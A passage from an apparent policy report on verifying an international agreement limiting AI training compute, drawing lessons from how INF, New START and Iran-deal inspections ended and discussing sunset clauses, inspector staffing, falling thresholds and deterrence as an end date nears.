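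MacCarthy and Klaus argue that scarcer computing could free developers from a race in which each spends heavily because the others do. If training costs more and is less likely to win customers for a rival, a company loses less by holding back. In the terms used earlier, G falls, so a weaker check is enough to deter cheating.

A halt to construction is also easy to confirm by satellite, but it does not affect chips already running. Developers could respond to a shortage by moving those chips from serving customers to training. A shortage would also make the existing checks harder to sustain, because a developer that cannot get more chips has better uses for the ones it uses for monitoring.

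## Arms-control inspections that ended and bodies that stayed

The promises AI companies made in 2026 were short-term or easy to withdraw. A treaty inspectorate, by contrast, could outlast the problem that justified it. Inspections can end because an agreed date arrives, because the inspectors have finished their job, or because relations between the governments break down. Three nuclear agreements provide examples of all three causes, but only one ended its inspections on schedule.

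### Thirteen years of missile inspections

The INF treaty permanently banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, but it allowed inspections for only 13 years (Reagan Library, 1987). During that time, the two countries could inspect each other's missile bases and watch each other's factory gates.

The inspections tapered off. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side could visit every listed base and support site to check the other's declared numbers. It could then make 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185. Visits to watch missiles being destroyed were extra.

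The two sides destroyed their last missiles in May 1991, according to a US official's account from International Information Programs, a government information service. So about two-thirds of the 185 visits took place over the next ten years, when inspectors only had to check that no missiles had come back.

The right to inspect ended on schedule at midnight on 31 May 2001. By then, the United States had carried out 540 inspections of all kinds and the other parties 311. Closing the permanent posts required a separate agreement, which the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had signed more than five months earlier (FAS, *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections*, 2000).

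The Arms Control Association reported that the Russian inspectors left the factory in Utah, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk because the START treaty gave them a separate right to monitor the same plant. START's verification provisions did not expire until December 2009. An end date removes inspectors only if no other agreement lets them stay, and AI data centres could easily come under several sets of rules at once, such as export controls and state audit laws.

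The ban lasted 18 years after the inspections ended. From at least 2013, the United States complained of Russian violations, and it withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Continuing the inspections might not have settled the dispute, because inspectors could visit only listed sites, not any other building they suspected. The treaty had no end date, but, as in MIRI's draft, a party could withdraw if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger. One government could therefore end the treaty on its own judgement, with six months' notice.

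### A treaty that lost its inspectors first

New START's limits and inspections were set to expire together. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one five-year extension. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and make 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Ten of these were short-notice visits to bases, where inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads.

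The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, Russia rejected American attempts to restart them in 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Thomas Wright, a former White House official, described the treaty's last years to RFE/RL as a "zombie extension". It expired on 5 February 2026, after more than five years without inspections.

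American intelligence agencies could still learn a lot without inspections. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), the State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. But NTI notes that in three annual reports in a row, the department could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. Satellite images show how many missile silos there are, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

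A compute agreement would lose more if its inspections stopped, because satellites reveal almost nothing about what chips are computing.

In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty lapsed without an agreement. The United States may also be losing the ability to carry out a successor treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to funding cuts at the agencies that would have to do this work. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

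### Temporary rules on a permanent base

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had several end dates. Under the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed it, restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional weapons expired in October 2020 and those on missile-related exports to Iran in October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The Council would have closed Iran's nuclear file on "termination day", 18 October 2025.

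Most of the deal's nuclear restrictions would eventually have expired too. But Iran would still have had to accept ordinary inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) indefinitely, along with the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives inspectors.

The strict inspection regime ended early for political reasons. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reinstated its sanctions, and Iran then stepped up its nuclear programme, according to Digital Journal. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", a procedure that restores UN sanctions and that no country could block. The sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to stop them, and only four countries voted for it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

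The Europeans had offered to postpone the deadline on conditions that included Iran meeting its inspection obligations and committing to talks with the United States. Termination day was less than two months away, so the Europeans had a reason to use snapback while they still could, and Iran may have had a reason to wait.

The IAEA, a permanent body, outlasted the nuclear deal with Iran, but that did not secure access for its inspectors. After the military strikes of June 2025, Iran passed a law requiring its Supreme National Security Council to approve any IAEA access, the Arms Control Association reports. The association also warned that any new talks might begin without an accurate inventory of what remained of Iran's nuclear programme.

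A register of AI chips would go out of date even faster. If inspectors were shut out for a year, millions of new chips could go unrecorded, judging by Epoch AI's counts, and inspectors would have to restart their search for undeclared sites.

### Work that inspectors can finish

The INF inspections could end on time partly because the missiles were gone, and ten more years of visits had let each side check whether the other was rebuilding them. The reference agreement has no such end point, because developers will keep starting training runs that have to be declared and checked.

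Some inspection work could still end. Registering existing chips resembles the first round of INF visits, which inspectors had to complete within 90 days. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the teams searching for existing chips could disband once those were registered.

The INF treaty also allowed monitoring at factory gates to end early. After the second year, both sides would lose the right to monitor if neither had assembled a relevant type of missile for 12 months, and they would regain it if assembly resumed. A compute agreement could likewise end the stationing of resident inspectors at a data centre that had gone a year without a large training run.

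Inspectors would have to return much faster than under the INF treaty, which allowed up to six months to set up monitoring after missile assembly began. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can finish a training run above the reference threshold in about one month. Until inspectors returned, sealed equipment left in place could slow the links between groups of chips.

### Lower thresholds, more sites

Koopmanschap and Barten describe two trends that would expand what inspectors have to cover. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability, so a threshold meant to cover that ability has to fall. Meanwhile, better chips fit the same compute into smaller buildings, and new methods may let developers spread a training run over distant sites or use consumer graphics cards.

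The table shows the effect of better algorithms alone. It starts at the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and reduces the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the estimate cited in MIRI's draft treaty. The runs last 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and the last column uses Pilz and Heim's counts from 2023.

| Years after the start | Threshold that covers the same ability | H100s needed | Data centres worldwide with enough power |
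|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,100 | Between the counts for years 0 and 4 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 120 | About 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP | 14 | No estimate |

At the visit lengths assumed in the verification budget, visiting each of 10,000 to 30,000 sites four times a year would take roughly 7,000 to 73,000 inspectors, compared with 67 to 3,200 in that budget. Many of the smaller data centres contain no AI chips, so fewer inspectors would be needed in practice, but someone would first have to find out which ones have AI chips. After six years, two servers with eight chips each would be enough for a run that the agreement was meant to cover.

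The monitoring might also extend to chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. If the thresholds were much lower, a simpler factory might be enough, which would give inspectors more reason to track chipmaking machines as well as chips.

Domestic politics could add to the pressure. War on the Rocks warns that opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. A government that had accepted quarterly visits might then have to ask for monthly ones to keep its legislature's support.

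This growth would undermine one of the main safeguards against abuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. One of its remedies is to monitor only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips used for several months. By the second year in the table, a covered run would need only about 1,100 chips for one month. The parties would have to give up either this safeguard or full coverage of the ability they feared.

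The reference agreement could avoid this dilemma by raising its threshold over time, if its purpose were to warn each government about the other's largest projects. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, a threshold that kept pace would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years, which takes about 160,000 H100s running for 30 days. Inspectors could then concentrate on a limited number of very large sites.

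Inspectors would stop seeing smaller training runs, including some that produced models as capable as the ones that first caused concern. That may be acceptable to a government that mainly fears falling behind. It would not satisfy one that fears a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because a model with that ability remains just as dangerous after a rival builds a larger one.

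Restrictions on algorithm research, like those in MIRI's draft, might slow the fall. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much time such restrictions would gain. The restrictions also require monitoring researchers, which could leave behind a more intrusive institution than the one governments were trying to keep small.

### Ways to make the checks lapse

A sunset clause ends a rule or body on a set date unless the parties renew it. The default outcome matters because the parties may not agree. New START was due to lapse in 2021 unless both presidents acted, and they extended it with two days to spare. Under snapback, sanctions would return unless the Security Council acted. It did not, and they returned. MIRI's draft has no end date, and either government could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to lift them. If inspections are meant to be temporary, they should end on a set date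 unless both governments agree to continue them.

The New START extension was also quick because the treaty already provided for it. The Senate took eight months to approve the original treaty, and a group of senators used the debate to demand a long-term plan and budget for modernising nuclear weapons, as Liang and Kimball recount. A compute agreement could likewise allow a single extension, which governments could use once without reopening every argument.

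Expiring licences do not make a regime temporary, because chips that depend on them would stop working if the regulator closed. Both countries would therefore have a reason to keep it open. Petrie and colleagues' binding commitments avoid this problem. The parties could also sign unlimited licences in advance and store them securely until the end date, but anyone who stole them could unlock all the chips early.

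A cap on staff would limit how many sites an inspectorate could cover. Suppose the parties allow 100 inspectors, each visit takes 40 days of staff time and each inspector works 230 days a year. They could make 575 visits a year, enough to inspect about 144 sites four times each. With 10,000 sites, they would visit each one about once every 17 years. Governments that wanted a much lower threshold, which would bring in many more sites, would have to renegotiate the cap openly or accept a rule they could barely check.

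Limits on keeping data are harder to check. A proposal in War on the Rocks would let the inspected party verify what monitors had retained, but deletion is hard to prove when copying leaves no trace. It is safer to leave the recordings with the data centre's owner and give inspectors only hashes, as the trusted-cluster scheme does. The owner could delete the recordings when the agreement ended, and the hashes alone would reveal little.

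The retention period must still be long enough for investigations. If owners deleted recordings after six months, inspectors could not use them to test the account of a whistleblower who came forward after a year. Deletion rules also cannot erase inspectors' memories or the photographs intelligence agencies have already taken.

Network taps and power meters are easier to remove than features inside a chip. A flexHEG's second processor, sealed in with the chip, would remain until the owner retired the hardware. A host government might keep even the removable devices to watch its own companies. An agreement could require joint teams to remove the devices and destroy their secret keys, under procedures agreed in advance like those for closing the INF inspection posts. The national laws that gave officials access to company logs would need the same end date.

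*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that if a monitoring tool can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. That would do little to help a company whose own government had kept the devices after the treaty expired.

With remote checks, there would be fewer people and devices to withdraw. FAS considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory in the near future. An FAS author has proposed using satellites to monitor nuclear forces, with the other side's cooperation.

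The INF treaty let each side request a display of some of the other's longer-range mobile missiles, up to six times a year for no more than three years. Within six hours of a request, the host had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and put the missiles on view, where they had to stay until 12 hours after the request. The owner of a data centre could similarly switch it off on request while a thermal camera on a satellite recorded it cooling. That would confirm that the site could comply with a shutdown, but would not show what its chips computed the rest of the time.

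### Preparing for the last day

A known end date lets both sides prepare for what comes after it. In July 2025, seven months before New START expired, the US Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The work could begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia had large stocks of spare warheads, and their deployed arsenals could nearly double if they loaded as many as possible.

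This preparation was legal, and American intelligence found no large-scale breach before the treaty ended. The record therefore gives more reason to fear rapid expansion afterwards than cheating in the final months. But this is a single case, and neither country had much to gain from loading warheads a little early.

FAS estimates that the loading would also take days or weeks for American bombers and many months for submarines, and that refilling empty missile silos would probably take several years. AI chips could be switched to other work much faster. The owner of a site with 100,000 H100s could have the code and data ready long before the end date and cross the reference threshold within three days after it.

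An approaching end date can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a government would gain 10 units of value by cheating and has a 30 per cent chance of being caught in time. If caught, it loses the rest of the agreement, which is worth 8 units for each year left. With five years left, the expected loss is 30 per cent of 40, or 12, which is more than the gain. With four years left, the expected loss falls to 9.6, and the government does better by cheating. A ten-year agreement would therefore deter this government for less than six years.

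The reference agreement may suffer less from this problem than a halt would. Governments no longer have to declare their runs once the agreement ends, so a government that breaks the rule in the last month gains only a month of extra secrecy. If G shrinks as quickly as L, the balance stays the same. Under a halt, G could remain large until the end, because a country that trained a forbidden model shortly before the deadline would start the next race in the lead.

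Governments could avoid a fixed end date by renewing the agreement every year so that it always had six years left. In the example, the expected loss would then stay at 14.4. If one government refused to renew, the other would have almost two years' warning before cheating became worthwhile. But a party that wanted to leave would have to accept inspectors for six more years, and a government worried about permanent monitoring might see little difference between that and having no end date.

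The order in which the rules end also matters. Under the INF treaty, inspections ended first and the ban continued, and Putin's offer would likewise have kept New START's limits without inspections. This is less risky for missiles than for training runs, because satellites can often count missiles but cannot see training runs. A compute agreement could instead end only its most intrusive checks first and keep declarations, power readings and limits on links between chips for another year. Each government would then have some warning if the other began moving its chips to a large new run.
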